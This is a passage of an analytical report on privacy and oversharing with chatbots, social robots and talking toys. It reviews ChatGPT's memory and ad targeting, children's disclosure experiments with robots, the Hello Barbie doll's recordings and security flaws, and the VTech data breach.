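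A note can also change the meaning of what someone said. A question about a cough that began on Tuesday may become a statement that the user has a persistent cough. Zaman and Hoque give a disguised example in which ChatGPT recorded that a user "undergoes outpatient medication-assisted treatment for opioid use disorder". In Nissenbaum's terms, the user shared the fact to get help with one problem, and the system made it available for every later one. A man in Cao's study appreciated a chatbot's sympathy when he asked how to cope with his father's death, but not when it offered the same sympathy later and he wanted a quick answer.

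Zaman and Hoque's numbers don't support their claim that chatbot memory tends to keep the riskiest details. High-risk and extreme-risk material made up about 3.6% of saved entries, the same share as in the conversations. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the health information in memory than in the chats. It is also unclear how many entries concerned health. Zaman and Hoque classed 41% as health-related, but they gave 82% of all entries the score reserved for text with no personal health information or only general questions.

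OpenAI has since replaced this system. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that draws on many conversations to build a picture of the user, so that later chats can "start from shared context rather than from scratch". OpenAI says a user who mentions being vegetarian once should get suitable suggestions from then on. The new system is also supposed to notice when a fact has gone out of date, such as a party planned for last Saturday. If that works for illnesses too, it would partly solve the problem of a cough being remembered as permanent.

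Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read and correct a "memory summary" and see which stored information shaped a particular answer. But Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer showed individual memory entries by default, and that they could no longer find the entries in the data users export. Outside researchers would therefore struggle to repeat either study on the current system.

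### Who else sees the conversation

Sharing features have made some chatbot conversations public. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google searches turned up thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health and relationships. Users had created a link to the chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it. OpenAI removed the option within days, calling it a short-lived experiment, and worked to remove the pages from search results. The following month, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's share button had published them on the open web without warning users.

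The ChatGPT users had technically agreed to the exposure, but a ticked box is weak evidence of what people expect. Someone who makes a link to send to a friend has one reader in mind. These cases are closer to proven oversharing than anything in the laboratory studies, though it is impossible to say how many of the users objected.

Advertising affects far more people. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads people see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. People who used the assistant could not opt out, although the change initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads.

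OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model uses several turns of the conversation to infer what the user may want, and that advertisers compete in an auction for the space. Someone who mentions a new baby and later asks about cars could therefore see an ad for a family car without having searched for one.

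How much of a user's history ChatGPT uses to choose ads depends on the settings. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reviews the privacy policy OpenAI published for the EU in August 2026. Personalised ads use earlier chats, account data and usage data, and require the user's consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest" for generic ads, a legal ground under the GDPR that does not require consent. The policy also mentions a free version without ads but with extra restrictions, which it does not describe.

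Press accounts differ on whether ChatGPT uses past chats to choose ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that the ads do not draw on past chats or memories, which seems to be true only of generic ads. In Brazil, Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reported that ChatGPT uses chat history to personalise ads, and that only adults see them.

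OpenAI told Teixeira's newspaper that it does not share personal data with advertisers, and when it announced its first ad tests in January 2026, it said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. These limits keep the transcript away from the advertiser, but they do not stop OpenAI from using what people say to decide which ads they see. An advertiser may also infer from a click that the person was discussing a related subject. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces more tools for measuring what happens after people see an ad, so advertisers will be able to learn more about how well those conversations sell their products.

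## Experiments with children and talking robots

Unlike most adults who use ChatGPT, children may not know that a company runs the robot they are talking to. They also often grow fond of robots quickly, so researchers have worried that children are especially easy to persuade to share personal information. One of the few experiments to measure what children disclose comes from a master's thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. In *Agents presenting themselves as Strangers during Privacy Permission Requests*, Zwart (2021) had 79 children aged 8 to 12 talk for five minutes with a machine that asked to use their personal information.

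### A robot that asks permission

Zwart varied the machine's body and whether the machine seemed to turn into a stranger when it asked for information. About half the children talked to a Furhat, a robot bust with a moving face projected onto it, and the rest to a Google Home Mini, a small smart speaker with a few lights. Both machines introduced themselves as Rob and said that a company called Robot B.V. had programmed them. In the stranger version, the voice became lower for each request, and the Furhat's face also changed into another man's. The stranger represented Robot B.V., but Zwart told the children this only afterwards.

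Children learn early not to do what strangers ask, but research that Zwart reviews suggests that they trust companies until about the age of 12. She hoped that a strange voice would make them as careful with the company as they are with strangers. A study of Amazon's Alexa had hinted that this could work. Alexa users often did not realise that another company ran the app they were talking to, but about 80% realised it with the quiz game Jeopardy!, in which the presenter's voice replaces Alexa's.

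The machine asked for the child's name, a phone number, the brand of the computer at home and the names of the two people the child was closest to. It gave a reason for each request, saying, for example, that the two names would help it better understand what kind of person the child was. Zwart scored a firm yes as 4, a hesitant yes as 3, a hesitant no as 2 and a firm no as 1, and averaged the four scores.

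| Machine | Children analysed | Name | Phone number | Computer brand | Two closest people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furhat, no stranger | 19 | 3.74 | 2.16 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Furhat, stranger | 15 | 3.73 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.18 |
| Speaker, no stranger | 20 | 3.95 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| Speaker, stranger | 6 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Neither factor made a statistically significant difference. Children averaged 2.36 with the Furhat and 2.38 with the speaker. They averaged 2.21 with a stranger and 2.45 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The stranger's effect also did not clearly differ between the two machines.

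The experiment was too small to rule out effects that would matter. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the thesis's averages, puts the stranger's effect on the score between a 0.6-point drop and a 0.1-point rise. For the robot's body, the interval extends about 0.35 points in either direction. Zwart analysed data from only 60 of the 79 children, partly because many did not think the new voice belonged to a stranger. Of the 20 who heard the speaker's voice change, 13 noticed and only six thought a stranger was talking. Excluding the others may have left the more suspicious children in the stranger groups, which would tend to exaggerate the stranger's effect, but there was still no clear effect.

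The averages also don't show that almost all the children gave their names, while most said no to the other requests. Many did not know a phone number and said they would have given one if they had, so some of those answers were not refusals. The score left out anything that children volunteered. Some told the machine about being bullied at school or feeling insecure about a medical diagnosis, which is much closer to confiding than naming the brand of a computer.

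Right after the conversation, Zwart asked the children who they thought had received their information. Of the 60 children, 21 said only Rob had, 23 thought the company had received something, and 16 said they had given no personal information, although nearly everyone had agreed to give a name. One boy of 11 said, "I think the robot is going to send everything to the company afterwards." A nine-year-old was sure that robots could be trusted because they put information in a secret file. In fact the machines saved nothing, and the only record was Zwart's video, from which she removed the private answers.

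The children remembered the machine's explanations well, averaging 3.9 out of 5 on a questionnaire about them. But those who remembered more did not disclose less (correlation −0.04), which suggests that even a well-timed spoken notice may not make children careful. In an earlier website experiment that Zwart reviews, a warning about being under 13 even increased what children disclosed, unless it came with a threat to email a parent.

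### Secrets and bullying

Zwart's experiment had no human listener, so it cannot show whether children tell robots things they keep from adults. Cindy Bethel, a roboticist, and two colleagues had tested this earlier with children aged four to six. An experimenter told each child a secret and asked the child to keep it. During a break in a game, an adult and a humanoid robot each tried to get the child to reveal it. According to Leite and Lehman's *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* (2016), the children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult. But the secret was the experimenter's, so telling it meant breaking a promise and revealed nothing personal about the child.

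Bethel's group later studied bullying, which children do hide from adults. In *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying* (Bethel et al., 2016), 60 children aged 8 to 12 answered a spoken questionnaire, half of them with a robot asking the questions and half with a person. Nine of the 60 said that somebody had bullied them in the past month, and the answers to the two kinds of interviewer differed little. The children were significantly more likely to tell the robot that fellow pupils got teased about their looks, but this was a report about other children, and a questionnaire with many items will often produce a difference or two by chance.

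A larger project at Mississippi State University asked children what they thought of their interviewer. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) analysed 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17, 75 conducted by robots and 67 by people. Two researchers in another room chose each line for both the robots and the people, who read theirs from a teleprompter behind the child's chair. The robots and the people therefore followed the same script, unlike Ellie and the human interviewers in the earlier comparison.

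Afterwards, 19% of the children who had talked to a robot brought up the idea that it would protect their privacy, compared with 7% of those who had talked to a person. Some also mentioned not being judged, 11% of those with a robot and 3% of those with a person. The difference was larger among children aged 12 to 17, where 44% of those with a robot mentioned privacy or a lack of judgement, compared with 15% of those with a person. Among younger children, the figures were 18% and 9%. Some children reasoned that a robot had nothing to gain by passing on what they said.

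Their confidence was misplaced, because two researchers were listening and three cameras and three microphones were recording the room. A researcher had told every child about the recording beforehand. A few children were warier, and one said they had held back because "it's a robot and I don't know where it was going to".

Henkel and colleagues had not yet analysed what the children said about bullying, so their figures cover only expectations and do not show that anyone told a robot more. When asked whether there were things a child could tell the interviewer but not other people, 55% said yes about a robot and 38% about a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. The children also thought that robots understood them less well. Among the older ones, 95% believed that the human interviewer understood how they felt, compared with about 65% for the robots. If children confide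 when they feel both understood and unjudged, as the adult experiments tentatively suggest, feeling less understood by a robot may offset much of the benefit of not feeling judged by it.

### The clinical case for telling a robot

Psychologists and psychiatrists have good reasons to want children to talk more freely. Nida Itrat Abbasi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested whether a robot could help detect anxiety and low mood. *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children* (2022) describes how 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spent 45 minutes with Nao, the small humanoid robot that Laban's team also used. Nao asked the children about happy and sad memories from the past week, showed them pictures to talk about, and gave them two standard questionnaires, one on mood and one on anxiety and depression. The children and their parents had already completed the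 anxiety and depression questionnaire online.

The team sorted the children into three groups by how likely they were to be struggling. Children with the most signs of difficulty gave the robot more negative answers, and those with the fewest gave it more positive ones. Abbasi and colleagues concluded that the children's answers to the robot revealed problems better than the answers either they or their parents gave online.

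One weakness of this comparison is that the team formed the groups from the mood questionnaire, which the robot had given. A child who felt gloomy that day would probably have been put in the struggling group and then given gloomy answers to the robot's second questionnaire too. The robot could therefore separate the groups better than the earlier online forms even if no child was more candid with it. The study also had no clinician's diagnosis to show which answers were true, and no human interviewer asked the same questions.

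The reasoning behind the work is still plausible. In Sarah Collins's (2022) account on the university's website, Abbasi says that changes in a child's wellbeing can be too subtle for the usual methods to catch. Some children told the robot things they had not shared in person or online. Abbasi suggests that children may see a small, unthreatening robot as a confidante and "feel like they won't get into trouble if they share secrets with it". If a frightened child tells a robot what they would hide from a parent, somebody can start to help. Micol Spitale, also on the team, said they did not intend to replace psychologists and saw the robot as a way to help children open up.

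The benefit depends on an adult hearing what the child tells the robot. A parent or guardian watched each Cambridge session from the next room with the researchers. In Mississippi, a researcher stepped in if a child became upset and gave the parent details of psychological services. Clinicians could tell a child that adults will hear the conversation, but it is unclear how much less openly the child would then speak. The Mississippi children knew about the recording, and some still expected the robot to keep what they said private. That may reassure clinicians who worry about losing a child's trust, but it also suggests that telling children about recording is not enough to make them understand it.

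The Cambridge researchers have since tried sessions over the internet, which could reach children who cannot easily travel to a laboratory. For *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions with a Social Robot* (2024), 40 children aged 8 to 13 each met Nao online three times, at least a week apart. The researchers recorded sound and video throughout, so repeated sessions build a sensitive record of each child.

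### What children think a machine knows

By about age four, children usually understand that another person may not know what they know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Leite and Lehman, who worked at Disney Research, tested whether children apply it to robots and how they react when a robot turns out to know something it shouldn't.

Twenty-eight children aged 4 to 10 took part. Each child made up a story about two superhero figures, then chose two new figures from a box and shut them in a treasure chest while the experimenter's back was turned. A hidden antenna under the table read electronic tags in the figures, so the researchers' software could identify the two missing ones. The child carried the chest to a robot called Jimmy, which two hidden operators controlled, and described the story to it. Jimmy then told its own story, using the figures the child had just mentioned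 for half the children and the figures in the closed chest for the other half.

Most of the children in the second half immediately looked to see whether the chest was still shut, which suggests they had assumed Jimmy couldn't know what was inside. Accompanying adults, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, rated each child's reaction from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Children aged 7 to 10 averaged 3.29 when Jimmy revealed the hidden figures and 4.60 when it did not. For children aged 4 to 6, the averages were almost the same, at 3.80 and 3.88. The younger children may have minded less or hidden their feelings better.

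The age difference is uncertain because girls also reacted more negatively than boys. The children whose secret Jimmy revealed and whom adults rated included only one older boy and one younger girl, so the researchers could not tell whether age or sex explained the result. They had also chosen a trivial secret to avoid upsetting anyone.

The children who had been uneasy rated Jimmy, the robot, as a worse storyteller, but there was no significant difference in how much they liked it or whether they wanted to play with it again. If the same is true of toys, parents cannot assume that a child who still likes a toy is comfortable with what it collects.

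It is also much easier to understand that a robot can't see into a closed box than that it sends speech to a company. Sonia Livingstone and colleagues reviewed 105 articles on children's understanding of privacy, and Zwart summarises their findings. Children aged 5 to 7 understand secrets and how to hide things, but the dangers they think of are physical, such as a sibling taking their tablet. Children aged 8 to 11 can name online dangers such as strangers, but still trust companies. From 12, they learn that their activity leaves data behind and become warier of companies, though they worry little about what might happen years later.

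Children younger than five know less about what these devices can do. Zwart describes a girl of two and a half who asked Alexa to name the colours of her crayons, assuming that it could see them. In another study that Zwart reviews, 26 children aged 3 to 10 tried two smart speakers, a toy robot and a chatbot, and 70% called all four friendly. When researchers interviewed children about the talking doll Hello Barbie, many did not realise that anyone else could hear what they told it.

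A six-year-old may be good at keeping a secret from a sister and still tell it to a toy, because the toy does not seem connected to anyone. Children may not grow out of this. In the Mississippi interviews, the 12- to 17-year-olds mentioned a robot's discretion more often than the younger children did, though they may just have been better at putting it into words. A teenager may know that apps collect data and still not think of a robot with a face as an app.

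### Young children and AI toys

The robots in these experiments all followed a script. Toys that use generative AI can reply to almost anything, and researchers have only begun to observe young children using them. The Cambridge observations of Gabbo came from a year-long project by Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre. CHIA, a Cambridge AI research centre that Gibson co-directs, describes the project in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) as the first systematic study of how such toys influence the development of children under five. The researchers observed children aged three to five with the toy, ran an online survey, and held focus groups with early-years educators.

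The researchers found that AI toys could support language development but often misunderstood children and were poor at social and pretend play. Personal details came up in ordinary conversation. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes a five-year-old, Charlotte, who chatted to an AI toy called Gabbo about her family, a heart she had drawn to represent them and what made her happy. Some of this information was about her relatives, who may not have known that a toy company would receive it.

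The conversation stopped when Charlotte told Gabbo that she loved it and got the reminder about guidelines. A kind reply would have been better for her, but it would probably also have kept her talking, and the company would have received more of what she said. Researchers who want toys to handle feelings better should consider this tradeoff.

The study was not designed to measure disclosure. It did not compare the toy with an ordinary teddy bear, and small children tell teddy bears about their families too. An adult also played alongside the child in at least some sessions, and could have encouraged some remarks and discouraged others. A better test would give the same children a silent bear, an AI toy and a friendly adult on different days. Coders who did not know which of these the child was talking to would then judge how personal the child's remarks were. Surprisingly, none of the studies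 here did this, though it would be cheap compared with developing a toy.

### Do children disclose more?

There is little direct evidence that children disclose more to machines than adults do, because none of these experiments tested both age groups with the same machine. Zwart reviews two findings that suggest they do. Children aged seven to nine were more likely than adults to go along with a group of three robots that gave wrong answers, and 12- to 14-year-olds posted more about themselves on MySpace, an early social network, than 15- to 18-year-olds did. But going along with robots is different from confiding in them, and the MySpace study did not include adults. The better reason to protect children is that they know less about who receives their words, so a child is more likely than an adult to be oversharing even when both tell a machine the same thing.

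The evidence that children tell a robot more than they would tell a person is thin, though the claim has been popular with researchers and reporters. According to Collins, Abbasi says that other researchers have found children more likely to reveal bullying to a robot than to an adult. Bethel et al. offer only slight support for this, since the one clear difference they found concerned the teasing of other pupils. The secret-sharing experiment found no difference. Children do seem to expect more privacy from a robot. This might matter most when they fear punishment, but neither comparison tested a secret that could have got the child into trouble.

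Whether children tell a robot more than a plainer device depends on what the device does. Zwart's speaker had no face, but it told jokes, asked about school and called itself Rob, and children told it about as much as they told the Furhat robot. The adults in Laban's study also said about as much to a speaker as to a robot. The children in the Cambridge study answered the Nao robot differently from an online questionnaire, but the way the team formed the groups makes it hard to know why. Children may well disclose more in conversation than on a form, as the adults in Zhan's trial did, but nobody has yet shown that adding a face or a body makes them disclose more.

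## Hello Barbie: a doll that recorded conversations

In November 2015, the American toymaker Mattel began selling Hello Barbie, a doll that asked children about their families and feelings and sent their answers to a company's servers. The software came from ToyTalk, a San Francisco company whose two founders had worked at Pixar. Unlike today's AI toys, the doll could speak only lines that people had written for it. *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) describes the writers at work and shows that they expected children to confide in the doll.

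### A scripted friend with a memory

To talk to the doll, a child held down its belt buckle. A microphone in the necklace recorded until the child let go, and the doll sent the sound over the home's Wi-Fi to ToyTalk, where software turned it into text. Martin Reddy, ToyTalk's co-founder and technology chief, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the software began guessing at the words while the child was still talking. The doll could therefore answer about half a second after the child finished. Reddy also said that ToyTalk could not just use existing speech recognition, because developers had trained it on adults, and children have higher voices and often repeat themselves. ToyTalk had instead collected tens of millions of children's utterances, partly through its own games and apps.

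To choose a reply, the software looked for words that the writers had predicted. When the doll asked how a child was, it answered "good" or "fine" with "Great! Me, too" and "bad" with a sympathetic remark. The writers prepared for nearly 200 answers to a question about favourite music. When the software recognised nothing, the doll used a remark such as "Really? No way!", which could keep the child talking. The script had about 8,000 lines.

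The writers also marked important questions with "flags", which made the software store a child's answers for use days or weeks later. Sarah Wulfeck, one of the writers, said the doll should always know that a child has two mothers, or that a grandmother has died and is best not mentioned. The doll could imitate a considerate friend who remembers a death only if ToyTalk kept a record of it.

Some of the doll's questions were small talk, such as "Do you have any pets?" and "Which sports do you play?", which appear on the cover of Mattel's *Hello Barbie Instruction Manual* (2015). Others were about relationships. In one game, the child handed out awards to family members, such as one for whoever always takes the last cookie. In another conversation, the doll said it had argued with its friend Teresa and asked the child what to do.

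During a test in August 2015, ToyTalk's writers took notes in a darkened observation room while a seven-year-old called Tiara talked with the doll. The doll said its sister was feeling jealous and asked whether Tiara had ever felt jealous. "Other people talking about me," she answered. Later it asked for something nice her own sister had done. Tiara said her sister had helped with a project and then destroyed it, and the doll replied, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!"

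In these exchanges the doll said something personal about itself before asking the child a question, much as Moon's computer had done with adults. Nobody seems to have compared it with a doll that only asked questions, or with an ordinary Barbie, so it is unclear how much the script increased what children told it. But Wulfeck did expect intimate conversations, and imagined a girl closing her bedroom door and asking the doll questions that she would not ask an adult. If a child mentioned being bullied, the doll was to suggest talking to a grown-up. This is sensible advice, but ToyTalk would already have had a recording of what the child said.

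### Objections and promises

The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, the American group now called Fairplay, tried to keep the doll from going on sale. In *Child Advocates Mobilize to Stop Mattel's Eavesdropping "Hello Barbie"* (2015), it demanded in March that Mattel halt production, and nearly 45,000 people signed petitions that spring. In November, *Advocates Say "Hell No Barbie" to Stop Mattel from Spying on Kids* (2015) listed eight reasons not to buy the doll. Some were about body image and creative play. The main privacy objection was that children confide in dolls without understanding that anyone else will hear. According to the group, employees of ToyTalk and of partner companies that ToyTalk would not name listened to the recordings. The group also warned that a child's answers would be valuable to advertisers and tempting to hackers.

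Mattel and ToyTalk answered that parents were in charge. "We put parents directly in control of their child's data," Reddy told Motherboard for its article *Bugs in 'Hello Barbie' Could Have Let Hackers Spy on Children's Chats*. The doll would not converse until a parent had created a ToyTalk account and given permission by email, and parents could delete every recorded conversation at any time. Mattel also promised that the doll contained no advertising and that nobody would use children's conversations to advertise to them.

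These protections were real, but they left the companies a lot of discretion. A parent could delete a recording, but an employee might already have listened to it. The Next Web's *Here's why privacy experts are concerned about Mattel's new Hello Barbie* (2015) quotes ToyTalk's privacy policy, which let the company use recordings to improve its speech recognition and for "other research and development purposes". The advertising promise covered advertising to the child but did not mention parents. The doll was scripted to talk about its sisters, whom Mattel also sold as dolls, and the campaigners complained that Mattel had not defined "advertise". They gave no evidence that either company had used a child's answers to sell anything, but they worried partly that a later privacy policy might allow it.

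ToyTalk also emailed parents to say that it would delete any personal information a child shared as soon as it became aware of it, according to a legal complaint summarised by Courthouse News. The company presumably meant details such as a surname or address, because the doll remembered other personal facts, such as a child having two mothers or a grandmother who had died.

### What the security researchers found

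Researchers began taking the doll apart as soon as it went on sale. Matt Jakubowski extracted Wi-Fi network names, account IDs and audio files of the doll's own lines. He said someone could use such information to get into the owner's home network and the child's recordings, but Mattel said that in the cases it knew about, nobody had reached any child's audio.

In early December 2015, the firm Bluebox Security and an independent researcher, Andrew Hay, reported a more worrying flaw in a ToyTalk server, which was open to POODLE, a known attack that forces computers to use old, weak encryption. Someone intercepting the traffic might then have been able to listen to children's conversations. Bluebox had warned ToyTalk in mid-November, and eWeek's *Hello Barbie Toy Security Issues Disclosed and Fixed Quickly* (2015) reports that ToyTalk began patching the same day. According to Motherboard's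 *More Security Vulnerabilities Found in Hello Barbie Toy's Servers*, Reddy later wrote that Hello Barbie had never used the affected servers, which would mean that the flaw behind the most alarming headlines never exposed anything said to the doll.

Bluebox also found that every copy of the phone app contained the same password, which was used to prove that the app was genuine. An attacker who discovered the password could have built a fake app to steal data, as Daily Herald's *Hello (hackable) Barbie* explains. ToyTalk had not fixed this when the findings came out. Reddy told TechNewsWorld's *Hello Barbie, Can We Talk About Your Security Issues?* that an attack was possible only while a parent was connecting the doll to Wi-Fi and would not give access to a child's recordings.

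The most thorough examination was Somerset Recon's *Hello Barbie Security*, published in January 2016. The San Diego firm found 14 flaws and rated ten low risk and four medium. Only two of the low-risk flaws were in the doll itself. Most of the others were in ToyTalk's websites and web services, where the firm could keep guessing a parent's password without being locked out. A parent's login gave access to the child's recordings. ToyTalk replied that it limited guesses to about 12 a minute, and that beyond this limit even a correct guess would appear to fail. It had fixed seven of the flaws by the time the report appeared, including password-reset links that never expired.

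Somerset Recon suspected that ToyTalk had done little or no testing before the launch and was relying on outsiders to report bugs for rewards. ToyTalk said that an outside security company had audited the system before the doll went on sale. None of these researchers reported that anyone had stolen a child's recording. The doll's encryption was fairly good, and the greater risk came from the stored recordings and the accounts that gave access to them.

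### The guest at the party

Hello Barbie could record children whose parents had never agreed to it, a problem that good security would not have solved. Ashley Archer-Hayes gave her daughter the doll at a birthday party on 2 December 2015. It recorded a friend's daughter who played with it there, although the girl's mother, Charity Johnson, had no ToyTalk account. Within days, the two mothers sued Mattel, ToyTalk and the certification programme kidSAFE. LaFreniere (2015) reported that their lawyers also sought to represent other families across the United States, including those whose children the doll had recorded without consent.

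COPPA requires a parent's consent. ToyTalk had obtained it from the parent who set up the doll, but that parent could not consent for somebody else's child. Johnson also had no account through which to hear or delete what her daughter had said. The complaint argued that the companies should have expected other children to use the doll, because children share toys. It's hard to disagree, especially about a doll that people would give as a birthday present.

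The mothers proposed that the companies detect when someone other than the owner was speaking, then delete the recording or ask for consent. To do that reliably, ToyTalk would probably have needed a voice profile of the owner, which is more sensitive than most of what children told the doll. The alternative in the complaint was a warning that the doll could lawfully be used only away from unregistered children under 13. Few families would follow such a warning, and Archer-Hayes said she would not have bought a doll that her daughter couldn't share. Deleting every recording as soon as the doll had replied would have protected guests without identifying them, but it would have left parents with nothing to review.

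ToyTalk responded that kidSAFE, whose programme the FTC had approved, had certified the doll as complying with COPPA. The courts never decided who was right. According to *Archer-Hayes v. ToyTalk, Inc. et al*, a summary by Perkins Coie, the law firm that defended them, the companies moved the case to federal court and asked it to dismiss the claims and send the dispute to arbitration. The mothers then dropped the case on terms that barred them from bringing the same claims again. The summary does not mention a settlement or explain why they dropped the case.

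### The parent as a second audience

Parents with an account could receive daily or weekly emails with access to the audio of their child's conversations, and could share clips on social media through ToyTalk's website. A child talking to the doll therefore had two unseen audiences, the company and the parent. In *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017) asked families about both.

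In August 2016, the researchers interviewed nine parent-child pairs in the Seattle area. The children, six boys and three girls, were aged 6 to 10. They played first with CogniToys Dino, a talking dinosaur that used IBM's Watson software to try to answer any question, and then with Hello Barbie. Each session lasted 40 to 70 minutes, and for part of it one researcher talked to the child while another interviewed the parent elsewhere. After playing with both toys, the children answered three questions.

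| Child | Can the toy remember what you say? | Would you tell it a secret? | Could your parent hear what you said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 6 | Yes | No | Depends |
| Boy, 10 | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Boy, 6 | No | No | No |
| Boy, 8 | No answer given | No | No |
| Boy, 6 | Some of it | Maybe | Probably |
| Boy, 7 | Yes, but deletes it | No | No |
| Girl, 9 | Maybe | Maybe | Probably not |
| Girl, 7 | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
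| Boy, 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

The University of Washington's *Kids, parents alike worried about privacy with internet-connected toys* (2017) is too sweeping when it says that "kids didn't know their toys were recording their conversations", since several of the children thought the toys remembered at least something. Most of them didn't realize that somebody else could listen. Only one, the six-year-old girl, explicitly said that a parent could hear if the toy was recording. The only two children who firmly said they would tell the toy a secret also believed that it remembered what they said. Perhaps they thought that what it remembered would stay with it, as a friend's memories do.

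One of those two was the six-year-old boy at the bottom of the table. His mother told him that everything he shared with Barbie would end up on the computer so that they could talk about it, and asked whether that would make it fun. "That's pretty scary," he said. This is about as close as the research comes to recording the moment a child learns who else could hear. He was objecting to his mother hearing what he said, and may or may not have minded ToyTalk hearing it. By the definition of oversharing used here, a child's objection counts even when the parent is happy with the arrangement.

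The parents had mixed feelings about listening to the recordings. One found the idea "creepy" and would have removed the recording function. She also doubted that she would have time to go through the files, and imagined her son using the doll to catch her saying something. Another thought the doll's questions were too dull for the answers to be worth hearing. One mother said that recordings could help if her daughter was going through something difficult and had made the doll an ally, though she would rather her daughter told her directly. Two parents said they would tell their child that the toy could record. None would share the clips on social media, and one pointed out that the child had not agreed to it.

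Several parents wanted the toy to alert them to bad language or worrying questions so they wouldn't have to listen to everything. McReynolds and colleagues point out that such alerts still require someone to record and process the child's words. Monitoring a child may therefore be incompatible with keeping companies out of the child's conversations.

Sharon Lamb, a psychologist who contributed to the campaign against the doll, argued that listening to the recordings makes the relationship between parent and child dishonest. She thought it acceptable to overhear a child's prayers at the bedroom door, but not to check regularly on conversations the child believes are private. Her argument seems persuasive for a nine-year-old with secrets, but less so for a small child whose parent is worried about bullying. Telling the child that a parent listens would remove the dishonesty, but it might also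 stop the child from confiding, as the threat of an email to parents did in the website experiment that Zwart reviews.

The parents gave consent with very little thought. During set-up, ToyTalk emailed each of them a large orange button labelled "I give permission", which covered both playing with the doll and recording the child. All of them clicked it without comment. One parent later tried the button for revoking permission, and the doll stopped working within a minute. The parents may have been less careful than they would be at home because researchers had given them the toy. The study covered only nine families, so it cannot show how common these reactions are, and the researchers deliberately avoided asking children to tell the toys a real secret.

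### How the doll ended

Mattel discontinued Hello Barbie in 2017, but children could still talk to the dolls they had (Raicu, *Speaking Ill of the Discontinued*). Apple bought PullString, formerly ToyTalk, in early 2019 (Raftery, 2019, *Apple Acquires Voice-Tech Company Behind 'Hello Barbie'*).

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 867* (2026) states that privacy concerns led to the doll's withdrawal, but offers no evidence. There were other possible reasons. When McReynolds and colleagues checked Amazon in 2016, 57% of the doll's 101 reviews gave it one star, many because of trouble with set-up and charging. Children in their study grew frustrated when the doll would not change the subject. Mattel had also reserved the right to end the app service after 15 October 2018 in the doll's original manual.

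The criticism may still have influenced Mattel's later designs. In the manual for another product, Hello Barbie Hologram, Mattel stated that the device did not store voice data. Parents could delete the original doll's recordings while the service ran, but it is unclear what happened to any they did not delete.

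## VTech and CloudPets: the toy breaches of 2015 and 2017

In November 2015, the month Hello Barbie went on sale, an intruder copied children's names, photographs and messages from the servers of VTech, a Hong Kong company that makes electronic learning toys. In February 2017, parents learned that the maker of CloudPets, soft toys that play recorded messages, had left its customer database open on the internet. Children used both companies' products to exchange messages with their families, and the companies kept copies. Neither company's products held open-ended conversations.

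### How the intruder got into VTech

Parents registered VTech's tablets on Learning Lodge, the company's app store. They could also turn on Kid Connect, which let a child exchange texts, photos and voice messages between the tablet and a parent's phone. The intruder told Motherboard that the breach began with a forum where people modified VTech's tablets for fun, and where one member had played the video game Doom on a tablet. The intruder then looked through VTech's websites and found that planetvtech.com, a games site for children, was vulnerable to an attack called SQL injection.

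When a visitor fills in a login box, the site puts the text into a database command, such as "find the account with this name". On a badly written site, the visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will carry it out. According to eWeek's *VTech Admits Lack of Database Security Opened Door to Hack*, a researcher publicly described this technique in 1998. In *When children are breached*, the security researcher Troy Hunt reports that VTech's site displayed its database command when he entered a wrong password.

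The intruder soon had full control of the server and moved on to others. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children's information* (2018), working passwords that VTech had left in a test environment (a copy of its systems for trying out software) helped him reach real customers' data. He took what he found to Motherboard because he thought VTech "would never listen" to him.

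VTech had not noticed the breach and, by its own account (VTech, 2018), began investigating after a journalist emailed on 23 November. It told customers on 27 November but did not suspend the affected sites until 29 November, which is also the last date it gives for unauthorised access.

### Parents, children and a year of messages

Early reports put the number of children at about 200,000, because the intruder had first shared files from Planet VTech and similar games sites. Hunt counted 227,622 children in those files and calculated that their average age was five when their accounts began. VTech's final count for Learning Lodge alone was 4,863,209 parent accounts and 6,368,509 child profiles, which included each child's name, gender and date of birth. About 1.2 million of those children had Kid Connect. These figures cover all the accounts and profiles the intruder could have reached,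 because VTech could not determine exactly what he had copied.

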